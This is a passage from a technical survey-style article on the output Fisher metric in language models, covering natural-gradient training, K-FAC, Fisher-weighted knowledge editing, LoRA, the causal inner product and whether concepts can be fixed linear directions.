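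Very large divergences are easier to interpret. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) treats a divergence of 12 nats or more as a sign that steering has disrupted the output so much that the intended answer is lost. This threshold is 1,200 times the budget in the worked example, so it is little help in choosing a small budget.

The evidence for fluency is less direct. Scalena and colleagues found that their KL-based rule kept the text more predictable than constant steering, but they used divergence to detect missing properties, not to limit damage. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* reports that its Fisher penalty kept coherence and diversity close to those of Best-of-N, which samples several ordinary replies and picks the one with the highest reward. This shows that the complete method can preserve quality, but not that equal divergences reduce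 quality equally.

A better test would steer along many directions at several fixed levels of whole-reply divergence and compare the quality of the replies. If quality varied widely at the same divergence, a KL budget would need a separate quality check. Human ratings would matter because automatic judges can disagree with people. When Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge with three human raters on open-ended replies, the judge failed their calibration check, with an average F1 score of 0.56 out of 1.

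## How does the metric relate to natural-gradient training and editing?

Unlike steering, training and most methods for editing facts change a model's weights, so a single update can alter the model's predictions on every text. To measure such an update by its effect on the output, we can pull the output Fisher metric $H$ back to the weights instead of to a hidden state.

### The natural gradient on weights

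Let $\theta$ be the weights of all layers below the unembedding, and $J_\theta$ the Jacobian of $\lambda$ with respect to those weights. For a small weight change $\delta$, the KL divergence averaged over contexts is about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[J_\theta^\top H J_\theta\big]$$

Amari's natural gradient uses the Fisher matrix $F$, which has the same form as the hidden-state metric $G$ but is averaged over the data because a weight change affects every context. A direction in weight space has zero length under $F$ only if it has no first-order effect on the prediction in any context in the data.

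Ordinary gradient descent takes the step $\delta$ that minimises $\delta^\top \nabla L + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\delta\|^2$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. Ollivier uses this form to show that gradient descent depends on a choice of norm. Replacing $\|\delta\|^2$ with $\delta^\top F\delta$ gives the natural-gradient step, $\delta = -\eta F^{-1}\nabla L$.

For a model with 8 billion weights, $F$ has 64 quintillion entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. Practical methods approximate it, and one common approximation contains the pullback metric $G$ as a factor.

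### One linear layer

Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $\Theta$ to give the output $o = \Theta x$. A weight change $\Delta$ moves the output by $\Delta x$. If $G$ is the pullback metric at $o$, the KL divergence in that context is about $\tfrac12(\Delta x)^\top G\,(\Delta x)$. As a matrix acting on the entries of $\Delta$, this is $xx^\top \otimes G$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Averaging over contexts gives the layer's part of $F$:

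$$F_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top \otimes G\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[xx^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}[G]$$

The approximation on the right is K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, write the second factor as the second moment of the gradients of $\log p(y)$ with respect to the layer's output. With labels sampled from the model's own prediction, this is $G$ averaged over the data. (A transformer applies the layer at every position, which adds terms to $F$ that couple positions. The formula above leaves these out.)

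In Llama models, the last matrix of each feed-forward network writes directly to the residual stream, so the metric at its output is the same $G$ as at the hidden state after that layer. In Llama-3-8B, this feed-forward matrix has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Its full block of $F$ would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries, while the two K-FAC factors have 222 million entries in total.

The factors also show how a weight update relates to steering. Suppose an objective has gradient $q$ with respect to the layer's output in one context. The K-FAC step is then proportional to

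$$\mathbb{E}[G]^{-1} q \,\big(\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}x\big)^\top$$

For any other input $x'$, this update moves the layer's output along $\mathbb{E}[G]^{-1}q$, which is the natural-gradient steering direction with an averaged metric. The size of the move is proportional to $x^\top\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]^{-1}x'$. K-FAC's second factor, $\mathbb{E}[G]$, therefore sets the direction of the change, and its first factor, $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, determines which inputs the change affects.

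K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to how sensitive the model is to the layer's output. Suppose two equally common contexts give a layer the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its single output is the first coordinate of the earlier hidden state in the three-token model. The top token has probability 70% in the first context, so $G$ is 0.84, and 98% in the second, so $G$ is 0.078. Raising the first weight by 0.1 affects only the first context and produces an average divergence of 0.0021 nats. Raising the second weight by 0.1 produces an average divergence of 0.0002 nats. K-FAC predicts 0.0011 nats for both.

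### Ollivier's backpropagated metric

In 2013, Ollivier first circulated a method that carries a metric backwards from a network's output through its units. For each unit, the method computes how strongly the unit's activity affects the output, then weights the second-moment matrix of the unit's inputs by this sensitivity. It averages the weighted matrix over the data instead of averaging the sensitivity and the input matrix separately, so it would get both weights in the example right.

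A diagonal approximation of the metric drops the terms that couple different units. In the three-token model, this removes the entry of −0.14 from $G$. The best step for raising the first token's log-odds then changes from (0.1, 0.35) to (0.1, 0), which is the same as the Euclidean step.

The backpropagated metric suits networks with many outputs because the computation per example does not grow with the number of outputs. Computing the exact Fisher matrix for each unit takes one backward pass per output, or over 100,000 passes per prediction in a modern language model.

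In Ollivier's test on 100-bit strings, with equal computing time for every method, ordinary backpropagation ended with a loss of about 36 bits per string with sigmoid units and 25 with tanh. The backpropagated metric and the exact unit-by-unit natural gradient both reached 0.3 to 1.5 bits. A variant that used the correct labels in place of the model's own predictions ended at 25 to 28 bits, so this choice can matter a great deal. These networks are tiny, and we can't infer from the result how large the benefit would be in a language model.

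### Editing facts by changing weights

Knowledge editing changes what a model states about particular facts without full retraining. After thousands of edits, the accumulated weight changes often damage unrelated abilities. Ikram and colleagues use K-FAC to limit this damage. They compute the factors on Wikipedia text, identify the weight directions with the largest predicted effect on the output, and remove those directions from every gradient step. The natural gradient instead keeps all directions and shrinks each in proportion to its effect.

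They first compared several versions of this projection in a small image classifier trained to recognise digits and then items of clothing. K-FAC preserved digit recognition about as well as the exact Gauss–Newton matrix. A projection based only on the covariance of the layer's inputs did worse. That covariance is essentially the first K-FAC factor, so the comparison suggests that the averaged pullback metric adds useful information.

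They then made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives results in percent for ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The model wrote its own answers, and another language model judged them. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Method | Edits, with question-answering context | Edits, without it | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
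| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| Input covariance only (Adam-NSCL) | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning one selected layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit took about four minutes, compared with more than seven hours for AlphaEdit, a widely used method that also projects edits away from directions associated with existing knowledge. But on WikiBigEdit, another set of facts, 73.9% of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded without the question-answering context, compared with only 28.4% of CrispEdit's. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer also preserved the model's general abilities without a Fisher matrix, although fewer of its edits succeeded.

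#### How much does the Fisher weighting add?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's projection is close to the identity matrix at its default setting. Removing the projection hardly changed the results across most of the range they tested, while adjusting the strength of a plain Euclidean penalty on the size of the update changed them a lot. Most of AlphaEdit's success therefore came from this penalty rather than from the geometry used to justify the method.

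Their own method replaces the Euclidean penalty with $\lambda_F \sum_{ij} F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2$, where $\lambda_F$ is the penalty's strength and $F_{ij}$ estimates the Fisher information of a single weight. If all the $F_{ij}$ were equal, the objective would be the same as that of AlphaEdit without its projection. Comparing the two methods is therefore close to comparing a Fisher penalty with a Euclidean one. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts for testing edits, the average of success, generalisation and specificity rose from 87.7 to 88.8 for Llama-3-8B, from 76.8 to 79.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 82.7 to 84.1 for Olmo-3-7B.

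These gains are small, but the estimate of $F$ is also crude. Yang and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which discards all coupling between weights, and they compute it from the correct answers to 1,000 MMLU questions. At the earlier layer of the three-token model, for example, the first diagonal entry of $G$ is 0.84, but using the gradient for one correct label would give 0.36 if the first token is correct and 1.96 if either of the others is. Averaging over many examples recovers the true value only if the labels occur as often as the model predicts. A better approximation might yield larger gains, but no result here tests that on the same objective.

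### Editing facts by changing hidden states

Picozzi reports a much larger gain for knowledge editing, but his edits steer the hidden state and do not change any weights. For each fact, he computes one displacement and adds it to the hidden state whenever a rule detects that a prompt concerns the edited subject.

He tested 30 held-out CounterFact edits in GPT-2. The Fisher and Euclidean displacements used the same rule, and he scaled both until they raised the log-odds of the new answer over the old one by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The Euclidean edit caused 10.6 times as much KL divergence on the other tokens (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4) and did worse on all 30 facts. The log-odds shift is far larger than the 0.4 nats in his path experiments, so the Fisher edit's advantage is not limited to tiny steps.

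A separate test in the larger GPT-2-XL gave smaller ratios. When each method raised the new answer's probability to 50%, the Euclidean step caused 4.2 times as much divergence on unrelated prompts as the Fisher step. Another baseline, which Picozzi labels "unpreconditioned", caused only 1.4 times as much. The Fisher step's measured advantage therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

In the same model, the complete editing system scored 100 out of 100 on standard measures, compared with 85.8 for ROME, a well-known weight editor. Much of that score comes from the rule, which switched the edit on for every relevant prompt and for only 0.2% of neighbouring ones. ROME has no such switch, so Picozzi does not treat the scores as a ranking. The rule recognised only 32% of the subjects' alternative names.

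### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two narrow matrices, $BA$, to a frozen weight matrix. At rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts far fewer numbers.

The Fisher matrix on the entries of the low-rank factors $A$ and $B$ always has null directions. For any small $r \times r$ matrix $X$, where $r$ is the rank, adding $BX$ to $B$ and subtracting $XA$ from $A$ leaves the product $BA$ the same to first order. *FILO* (2026) proves that the map from the two factors to their product has exactly $r^2$ such directions when both factors have full rank, which is 256 per adapted matrix at rank 16. Natural-gradient training therefore needs damping or another way to handle these directions, even if every direction in the original weights affects the output.

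Picozzi applied the natural gradient to both factors, using the Fisher matrix summed over training examples. In Pythia-410M with rank-16 adapters, Adam caused 60 to 250 times as much off-target change as the natural gradient for the same change on the training objective. In Pythia-70M with rank-4 adapters, he compared the natural gradient with a tuned AdamW that had a penalty on KL divergence. AdamW with this penalty caused only 1.57 times as much divergence on held-out prompts as the natural gradient (95% interval 1.14 to 1.98), across three levels of training gain, eight random seeds and 16 prompts.

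#### What the gap between 60 and 1.57 means

The two experiments differ in model, rank and measure, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the baseline. But there is a good reason to expect a KL penalty to close much of it. Adam without a penalty follows only the training objective, and nothing in that objective limits changes elsewhere. A penalised optimiser looks for the update that minimises

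$$-q^\top\delta + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where $q$ is the direction of improvement and $\mu$ the strength of the penalty, provided the update is small. The minimum is at $\delta = \frac{1}{\mu}F^{-1}q$, the natural-gradient step.

The two methods should therefore reach similar updates, given enough training steps and the same prompts in the penalty and in $F$. Most of a 60-fold gain over plain Adam could come from including preservation in the objective at all. The 1.57 figure better indicates what the explicit metric adds, although it comes from one very small model. Running all three optimisers on the same model, rank and prompts would show how much of the gap the penalty explains.

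The metric may still save computation. With a penalty, the optimiser must keep evaluating reference texts during training, whereas Ikram and colleagues compute their K-FAC factors once and reuse them for later edits. Their method preserved general abilities well with as few as 100 reference samples.

Less off-target divergence also doesn't guarantee better fine-tuning. Picozzi measured task transfer and retained capabilities separately and found no support for a broader claim. Liu and Ghezelbash (2026), in *Between Gradient and Natural Gradient*, studied how to initialise LoRA from the gradient of the task loss. They varied how strongly a curvature estimate reshapes that gradient and searched over learning rates for each setting. No fixed strength was best across tasks, and the best setting often lay between the plain gradient and the fully corrected one. They measured task performance rather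 than preservation, so their result doesn't contradict Picozzi's, but it does mean that a full natural-gradient correction is a poor default when the only aim is to learn the task.

### Dictionary learning uses another metric

Picozzi also lists dictionary learning among the operations that the geometric correction improves. He planted known feature directions in real hidden states of Pythia-410M and trained sparse autoencoders to recover them, multiplying each decoder update by the damped inverse of $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$, where $c$ is the vector of feature activations. The average cosine similarity between learned and planted features rose from 0.167 to 0.480, and it increased for all three random seeds. The share of features that were active at least once rose from 22% to 62%.

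The matrix $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$ does not contain $H$ or $G$. The decoder is a linear layer with input $c$, and its squared reconstruction error weights all output directions equally, so its Gauss–Newton matrix is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[cc^\top] \otimes I$. K-FAC for a language model has the averaged pullback metric in place of $I$. The result supports correcting for correlated feature activations, but it is not evidence for measuring hidden states by their effect on the next token.

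## When is one global inner product enough?

The pullback metric $G$ differs from one hidden state to the next, so a researcher who uses it has to recompute it for every prompt, and the angle between two concepts changes each time. A global inner product avoids this by using one fixed matrix at every hidden state, but it mismeasures some steps, by an amount that depends on how much the local metric varies.

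### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive a global inner product from the meanings of words. They start with pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the model represents the concept linearly, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors points in about the same direction for every such pair.

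Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays the same. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because they can't vary independently. A causal inner product makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that if we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a causally separable one. Let $C$ be the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, with every token counting equally. For two differences $u$ and $v$ between unembedding vectors, the causal inner product is

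$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top C^{-1} v$$

To steer towards a concept with direction $\beta$, they add a multiple of $C^{-1}\beta$ to the final representation. A token's value on the concept is $\beta^\top C^{-1} w_y$, the amount by which this vector raises its logit. For two concepts with directions $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the covariance of these values over the vocabulary is

$$\beta_1^\top C^{-1}\, C\, C^{-1} \beta_2 = \beta_1^\top C^{-1}\beta_2$$

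So if the values are uncorrelated, the directions are orthogonal.

Orthogonality does not determine how long each concept's direction should be, so one positive number remains free for each coordinate. The model that Park, Choe and Veitch tested has 4,096 of these numbers. They set them all to one and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. For concepts in the basis their theorem uses, another choice would change the length of the steering vector but not its direction.

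#### Evidence from LLaMA-2

The test on LLaMA-2 7B covered 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and its direction was the average difference over those pairs. For 26 of the concepts, a pair left out of the average lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

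Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs.

The Euclidean inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2. The researchers suggest that training may have left $C$ close to a multiple of the identity, which would make the two inner products nearly agree. The causal inner product still reflected the concepts' meanings better. Under the Euclidean product, the direction from common to uncommon words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and English-to-French had little overlap with French-to-German. In Gemma-2B, only the causal product reflected the concepts' meanings.

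They also steered the model with $C^{-1}\beta$ in 15 contexts that called for "king". The male-to-female vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king". After "Long live the", it made a form of "queen" the most likely word at every strength they tried. The vector isolated gender only approximately. "Queen" ranked above "queen" before steering but below it at higher strengths, so steering also shifted the odds between capitalised and lower-case forms.

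*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this kind of orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. It also challenges *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, the follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues, which extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so orthogonality between unrelated concepts is weak evidence for any particular inner product. The overlap between related concepts, the contrast with the Euclidean product in Gemma and the steering results are stronger evidence.

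The causal inner product is still in use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to put final representations and unembedding vectors in the same space.

### The link to the output Fisher metric

The causal inner product measures differences between unembedding vectors, which act as covectors on the final representation. To compare it with $H$, we need the inner product it induces on displacements of $\lambda$. The causal inner product maps a covector $\beta$ to the displacement $C^{-1}\beta$, so the induced inner product has matrix $M = C$, and a displacement $\delta$ has squared length $\delta^\top C\delta$.

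The output Fisher metric is also a covariance of unembedding vectors, but it weights each token by its current probability. If all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, then

$$H = \frac{1}{V}\sum_y (w_y - \bar w)(w_y - \bar w)^\top = C$$

So the causal inner product gives displacements the same lengths as the local Fisher metric does at a point where the model assigns every token the same probability. Steering with $C^{-1}\beta$ amounts to computing a natural-gradient step at that point and using that same step everywhere.

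In a model without a constant term in its logits, the point is $\lambda = 0$. A model with RMS normalisation almost never reaches it, because the normalisation keeps the final representation away from zero. Real predictions also concentrate on far fewer tokens.

Both metrics are independent of the coordinates of the final representation, because $C$ transforms by the same rule as $H$. Coordinate independence is therefore a reason to prefer either metric to the Euclidean product, but it is not a reason to choose the global one over the local one or vice versa.

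Chentsov's requirement about splitting outcomes does distinguish $H$ from $C$. If the token "cat" were split into two interchangeable tokens that shared its probability, $H$ would stay the same, but $C$ would count "cat" twice. The causal inner product therefore depends on how the tokenizer divides up the language, including how many rare tokens it has.

### One step at two predictions

In the three-token model, the first coordinate of $\lambda$ is the log-odds of the first token against the third. Suppose we want to raise it by 0.2 at two different predictions. At the first, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At the second, they are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45. The vocabulary covariance is

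$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.222 & -0.111 \\ -0.111 & 0.222 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, that the quadratic formula predicts for each step.

| Metric used to choose the step | Step | First prediction | Second prediction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.2, 0) | 0.0042 | 0.00095 | 0.00258 |
| Vocabulary covariance $C$ | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.0022 | 0.0017 | 0.00195 |
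| Average of the two local metrics | (0.2, 0.08) | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 0.00191 |
| Local metric $H$ | (0.2, 0.175), then (0.2, 0.02) | 0.00175 | 0.0009 | 0.00133 |

At the first prediction, the global step causes about half as much divergence as the Euclidean step and only 26% more than the best step. At the second prediction, it causes 79% more than the Euclidean step.

The second coordinate explains both results. It raises the second token's logit by 0.1 to offset that token's loss of probability, which is exactly enough when the three tokens are equally likely. At the first prediction, 0.1 is too small, so the second token still falls from 20% to 18.8%. At the second prediction, the first token has only 5% of the probability, so raising it takes very little from the others. There, 0.1 is too large, and the second token rises from 50% to 52%.

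### Log-odds and probabilities

Adding a fixed vector $\delta$ to the final representation changes the log-odds between tokens $a$ and $b$ by exactly $\delta^\top(w_a - w_b)$, whatever the prompt and however large $\delta$ is. The causal inner product uses this to change the log-odds for one concept without changing those for separable concepts.

In their later work on dual steering, Park and colleagues criticise this approach because the probabilities of two tokens can change with the logits of other tokens, even if the log-odds between the two stay constant.

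A vocabulary of four words, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", illustrates this. The first coordinate of each unembedding vector is 1 for the female words, and the second is 1 for the French words. Gender and language are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, so the global steering vector for gender changes only the first coordinate. In a passage about an English king and a French queen, the model gives "king" and "reine" probabilities of 45% each, and "queen" and "roi" 5% each.

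Raising the first coordinate by 1 doesn't change the odds of "reine" against "queen" or of "roi" against "king". But the total probability of French words rises from 50% to 68%, because in this passage most of the probability on female words is on a French word. The local metric reflects this correlation, so its step also lowers the second coordinate by 0.8, which keeps the French total at about 49%.

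The local step also has a drawback, because it raises the total probability of the female words only to 59%, while the global step raises it to 73%. The global step is better for changing gender alone, since it leaves the choice of language within each gender exactly unchanged. If the aim is to preserve the model's overall predictions, the local step is better, with a KL divergence of 0.05 nats instead of 0.12.

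### What a fixed metric offers

We can compute $C$ once from the unembedding matrix, without a Jacobian or any prompts, and reuse each steering vector in every context. Each pair of concepts also has a single angle, so we can compare concepts without choosing a context first.

The global product is also more stable. $C$ covers the whole vocabulary, so unlike $H$ it does not shrink when a prediction becomes confident, and solving with it depends much less on damping. $C$ could therefore also serve as the damping matrix. Solving with $H + \alpha C$ instead of $H + \alpha I$ would give the same step in any coordinates and would move towards the causal inner product in directions where $H$ is small.

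These advantages apply at the final layer. Pulling $C$ back to an earlier layer gives $J^\top C J$, which varies with the hidden state because the Jacobian $J$ does. Park, Choe and Veitch leave intermediate layers to future work. Wang and colleagues found more off-target change in two of their three models when they steered earlier layers with $H$ alone, so omitting the Jacobian there is not safe.

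### Averaging the metric over prompts

Averaging the pullback metric over a set of prompts gives a fixed matrix that works at any layer and reflects predictions the model actually makes:

$$\bar G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n G_i$$

If we apply the same small step $\delta$ to all $n$ prompts, the average KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top\bar G\delta$. So for a shared objective with gradient $q$, a step along $\bar G^{-1}q$ produces a given first-order change with the lowest average divergence. In the table above, the step from the averaged metric has the lowest average divergence of the three fixed steps, though it is only 2% lower than with $C$.

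Prompts on which the model is uncertain dominate the average because $H$ is larger for them. An averaged metric may therefore be worse at preserving confident predictions.

At the final layer, one might hope to avoid the averaging by weighting each token in $C$ by how often the model predicts it. This gives a different matrix. If $C_{\text{freq}}$ is the frequency-weighted covariance, the law of total variance says that

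$$C_{\text{freq}} = \mathbb{E}[H] + \mathrm{Cov}(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the dual coordinate of each prediction. The extra term measures how much predictions differ between contexts, which does not affect what a small step does within any of them. For the two predictions in the table, the top-left entry of $C_{\text{freq}}$ is 0.234, but that of the averaged metric is only 0.129.

#### Updates that work on new prompts

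Picozzi tested a metric averaged over four reference prompts, which represented the behaviour to preserve. Four separate donor prompts supplied the objective, either preferring true statements or reducing sycophancy. He solved for one update, then applied it to eight new prompts without computing any gradients on them.

The experiment covered four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters, two objectives and three sizes of change. In all 24 combinations, the average change on the eight new prompts was in the intended direction. For the same change on the donor prompts, Euclidean updates caused 2.9 to 6.3 times as much KL divergence on continuations of the reference prompts, and updates that used a Fisher metric from the donor prompts caused at least twice as much.

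The comparison with the donor metric shows that the choice of prompts matters. A Fisher metric preserves predictions on the prompts it was averaged over, and here the donor metric preserved predictions on the donor prompts but allowed larger changes on the reference prompts.

The main weakness is that Picozzi measured the divergence on continuations of the same four prompts he used to build the metric. The experiment shows that the intended change carries over to new prompts, but testing whether the protection does too would require measuring divergence on new reference prompts. The CrispEdit results on weight editing are more encouraging, since edits made using a metric averaged over 100 text samples preserved scores on separate tests of general ability.

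#### Predicting the local metric

A network can also learn to predict the local metric, so the metric still varies between inputs but doesn't require computing a Jacobian each time. Bond and colleagues train such a network on vision transformers. From an image's features, it predicts the 20 directions to which the output is most sensitive and how sensitive it is to each. Before training, they use about 140 pairs of Jacobian products to check how much of the sensitivity 20 directions could capture.

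Some uses need only a score for each image token, which a network with 310,000 parameters predicts. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the Jacobian-based ranking for one image embedding, but only about 0.20 for a depth estimator whose sensitivity is spread evenly over the tokens. Discarding half the tokens based on these scores added 25% less depth error than an existing method did. In that work, the approach was not tested on language models, whose output is a distribution over tokens instead of a depth map.

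### The Local Interaction Basis

Averaged sensitivity also has an earlier use in interpretability. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, used it to look for a set of directions that would each correspond to one meaningful feature. The method starts at the final layer and works backwards. At each layer it takes two steps:

1. It finds the principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most. It drops those with almost no variation and rescales the rest to unit variance.
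2. It computes the Jacobian $J$ from this layer to the next for many inputs and averages $J^\top J$. The eigenvectors of the average become the new directions. It drops those with almost no effect and scales the others by the strength of their effect.

After the first step, a unit of movement in any direction is one standard deviation of the data. The eigenvalues in the second step therefore reflect both how much the data varies along a direction and how much the next layer responds to it. A variant uses the Jacobian to the final layer instead of the next one. Its average of $J^\top J$ resembles the averaged pullback metric, except that it uses Euclidean distance at the final layer in place of $H$. The two variants gave similar results, and Bushnaq and colleagues preferred the next-layer version because it takes less computation.

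In small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis was better than ordinary principal components at leaving out directions that later layers ignore. Across five training runs, the leading principal components in the middle layer included 14 apparently irrelevant directions, while the new basis included only 3. However, the new basis's directions were not clearly easier to interpret.

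The method did best on a small image classifier. At each layer, it found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several. Setting each image's value along that direction to the average for its true category raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports this interpretation of the direction.

The method did not carry over well to language models. In GPT-2 Small, it gave slightly sparser connections between layers than principal components did, but the directions were no easier to interpret. Apart from a few that tracked a token's position in the text, randomly selected directions had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the model has more features than coordinates, in which case no basis can give each feature its own direction.

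The Local Interaction Basis paper proposes extending its method to larger sets of directions. End-to-end sparse dictionary learning already allows more features than coordinates.

The failure in GPT-2 is evidence against interpreting the eigenvectors of an averaged metric as concepts. It is weaker evidence against using such a metric to measure the size of a change or choose a steering direction, since neither use requires individual eigenvectors to represent concepts.

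### Measuring what a global product loses

For a given prompt, we can calculate how much worse a global product is than the local metric. If $M$ is the fixed matrix, the step it recommends is proportional to $M^{-1}q$. The KL divergence of this step exceeds the minimum by the factor

$$\frac{(q^\top M^{-1} G M^{-1} q)\,(q^\top G^{-1} q)}{(q^\top M^{-1} q)^2}$$

Setting $M = I$ gives the earlier formula for the Euclidean step. Multiplying $M$ or $G$ by a constant changes nothing, so a global product only has to match the shape of the local metric, not its size. If the metrics at two prompts differ only in scale, the same direction is best for both, but the right strength differs. A search on the measured KL divergence can set the strength for each prompt.

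The earlier upper limit on the Euclidean factor also applies here if we replace the condition number of $G$ with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $M^{-1}G$. With $M = C$, the limit is 1.26 at the first prediction in the table and 2.2 at the second, and the actual factors are 1.26 and 1.9. In a real model the limit is again too high to be useful. The factor itself is still informative if we add damping to $G$, and computing it takes one natural-gradient solve and one more Jacobian-vector product per prompt.

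None of the experiments covered here include this comparison for the causal inner product. Park and colleagues, three of whom had proposed the causal inner product, test dual steering only against Euclidean steering. Picozzi's main comparisons are with Euclidean updates and, for reusable updates, with the donor metric. Wang and colleagues also don't use the causal inner product as a baseline. Some of the reported advantage over Euclidean steering might therefore come from correcting for the uneven spread of the unembedding vectors, which $C$ does without a local metric.

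The final layer would be the easiest place to test whether one global inner product is enough, because neither method needs a Jacobian there. Researchers could add steering with $C^{-1}\beta$ to the dual-steering experiments on Gemma-3-4B and compare off-target change at equal concept probability. Including both confident and uncertain predictions would matter, because $C$ describes a model that is uncertain about everything.

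## Can concepts be fixed linear directions if the metric varies?

The pullback metric seems to conflict with the linear representation hypothesis. The argument has three premises:

1. A model represents a concept as one fixed direction in its representation space.
2. Comparing directions at two different states requires lengths and angles.
3. Lengths and angles under the output-based metric change from state to state.

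If all three hold, it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to have the same direction in two contexts.

The third premise is true at the final layer of any softmax model. If $H$ were constant, the log-normaliser $A$ would be quadratic, and the KL divergence would grow with the square of the step size, however large the step. With a finite vocabulary, the divergence eventually grows linearly, so $H$ must vary.

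The second premise is the weak one. On a map with longitude and latitude as coordinates, "ten degrees east" is the same displacement everywhere, although it covers 1,113 km at the equator and 557 km at 60° north. Angles also change, so one degree north plus one degree east is a heading of 45° from north at the equator but 27° at 60° north. We can still tell whether two displacements have the same coordinates by subtracting one from the other.

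Whether the metric matters therefore depends on what someone means by a fixed direction. Four different claims are in use.

### Reading a concept with a fixed probe

A probe computes $\beta^\top\lambda + b$, which involves no length or angle. The metric can vary in any way without changing a single reading.

Fitting the probe can still introduce a metric. Penalising the squared length of $\beta$ assumes a Euclidean length for covectors, so the fitted probe depends on the coordinates. Using the difference between two average final representations as a probe also assumes a metric, because that difference is a displacement. Park and colleagues tested two probes, and both worked, although only the difference in average dual coordinates is a covector by construction.

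A single probe may not fit all contexts. Along the steering paths in Gemma, for example, states with the same probe reading had different concept probabilities. This failure of linearity would occur under any metric.

Linear probes can use the output geometry as input. Picozzi described each prompt by its Fisher–Rao distances to 40 fixed anchor prompts and trained a linear classifier to sort prompts into eight semantic categories. The classifier was right 72% of the time on new prompts in the same model and 66% in other models, compared with 12.5% by chance.

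### Shifting log-odds by a constant amount

Adding a fixed $\delta$ to the final representation changes the log-odds between two tokens by exactly the same amount in every context, regardless of the metric. The causal inner product relies on this fact.

The guarantee is algebraic, so it is weak evidence that a concept has a direction. We can choose a list of token pairs and solve for a $\delta$ that raises the log-odds of each pair by 2. A solution exists whenever the differences between the paired unembedding vectors are linearly independent, which is possible for up to 4,096 pairs in a model of that width. The pairs need not have anything in common, so one vector could raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "seven" over "blue". Testing the vector on pairs that weren't used to choose it gives better evidence, as in the LLaMA-2 test of the causal inner product.

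The same change in log-odds also changes probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. In the three-token model, the shift (0.2, 0) raises the first token's probability from 70% to 74%, but from 98% to only 98.4%.

In a model with RMS normalisation, the shift $\delta$ is exact only if it is added after the normalisation. The normalisation keeps every final representation on one fixed ellipsoid, and adding $\delta$ usually moves the representation off it. The softmax still turns the result into probabilities, but the unsteered model could not have produced that representation.

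### Changing a concept at the least cost

The shortest small step under the metric $H$ that changes a probe $\beta$'s output by a given amount is a multiple of $H^{-1}\beta$. A fixed vector can give the shortest step at every state only if it points along $H^{-1}\beta$ at every state, even though $H$ changes between states.

In the three-token model, take the probe for the log-odds of the first token against the third. Solving $H\delta = \nu\beta$ gives a step proportional to

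$$\left(1,\; \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_3}\right)$$

The second entry is the first token's share of the pair's probability. As that share rises from 1% to 99%, the best direction turns from almost (1, 0) to almost (1, 1), a change of about 45 degrees in the stored coordinates. Successful steering raises the share, so the best direction turns during a single intervention on a single prompt. This is why Wang and colleagues update their direction at every step.

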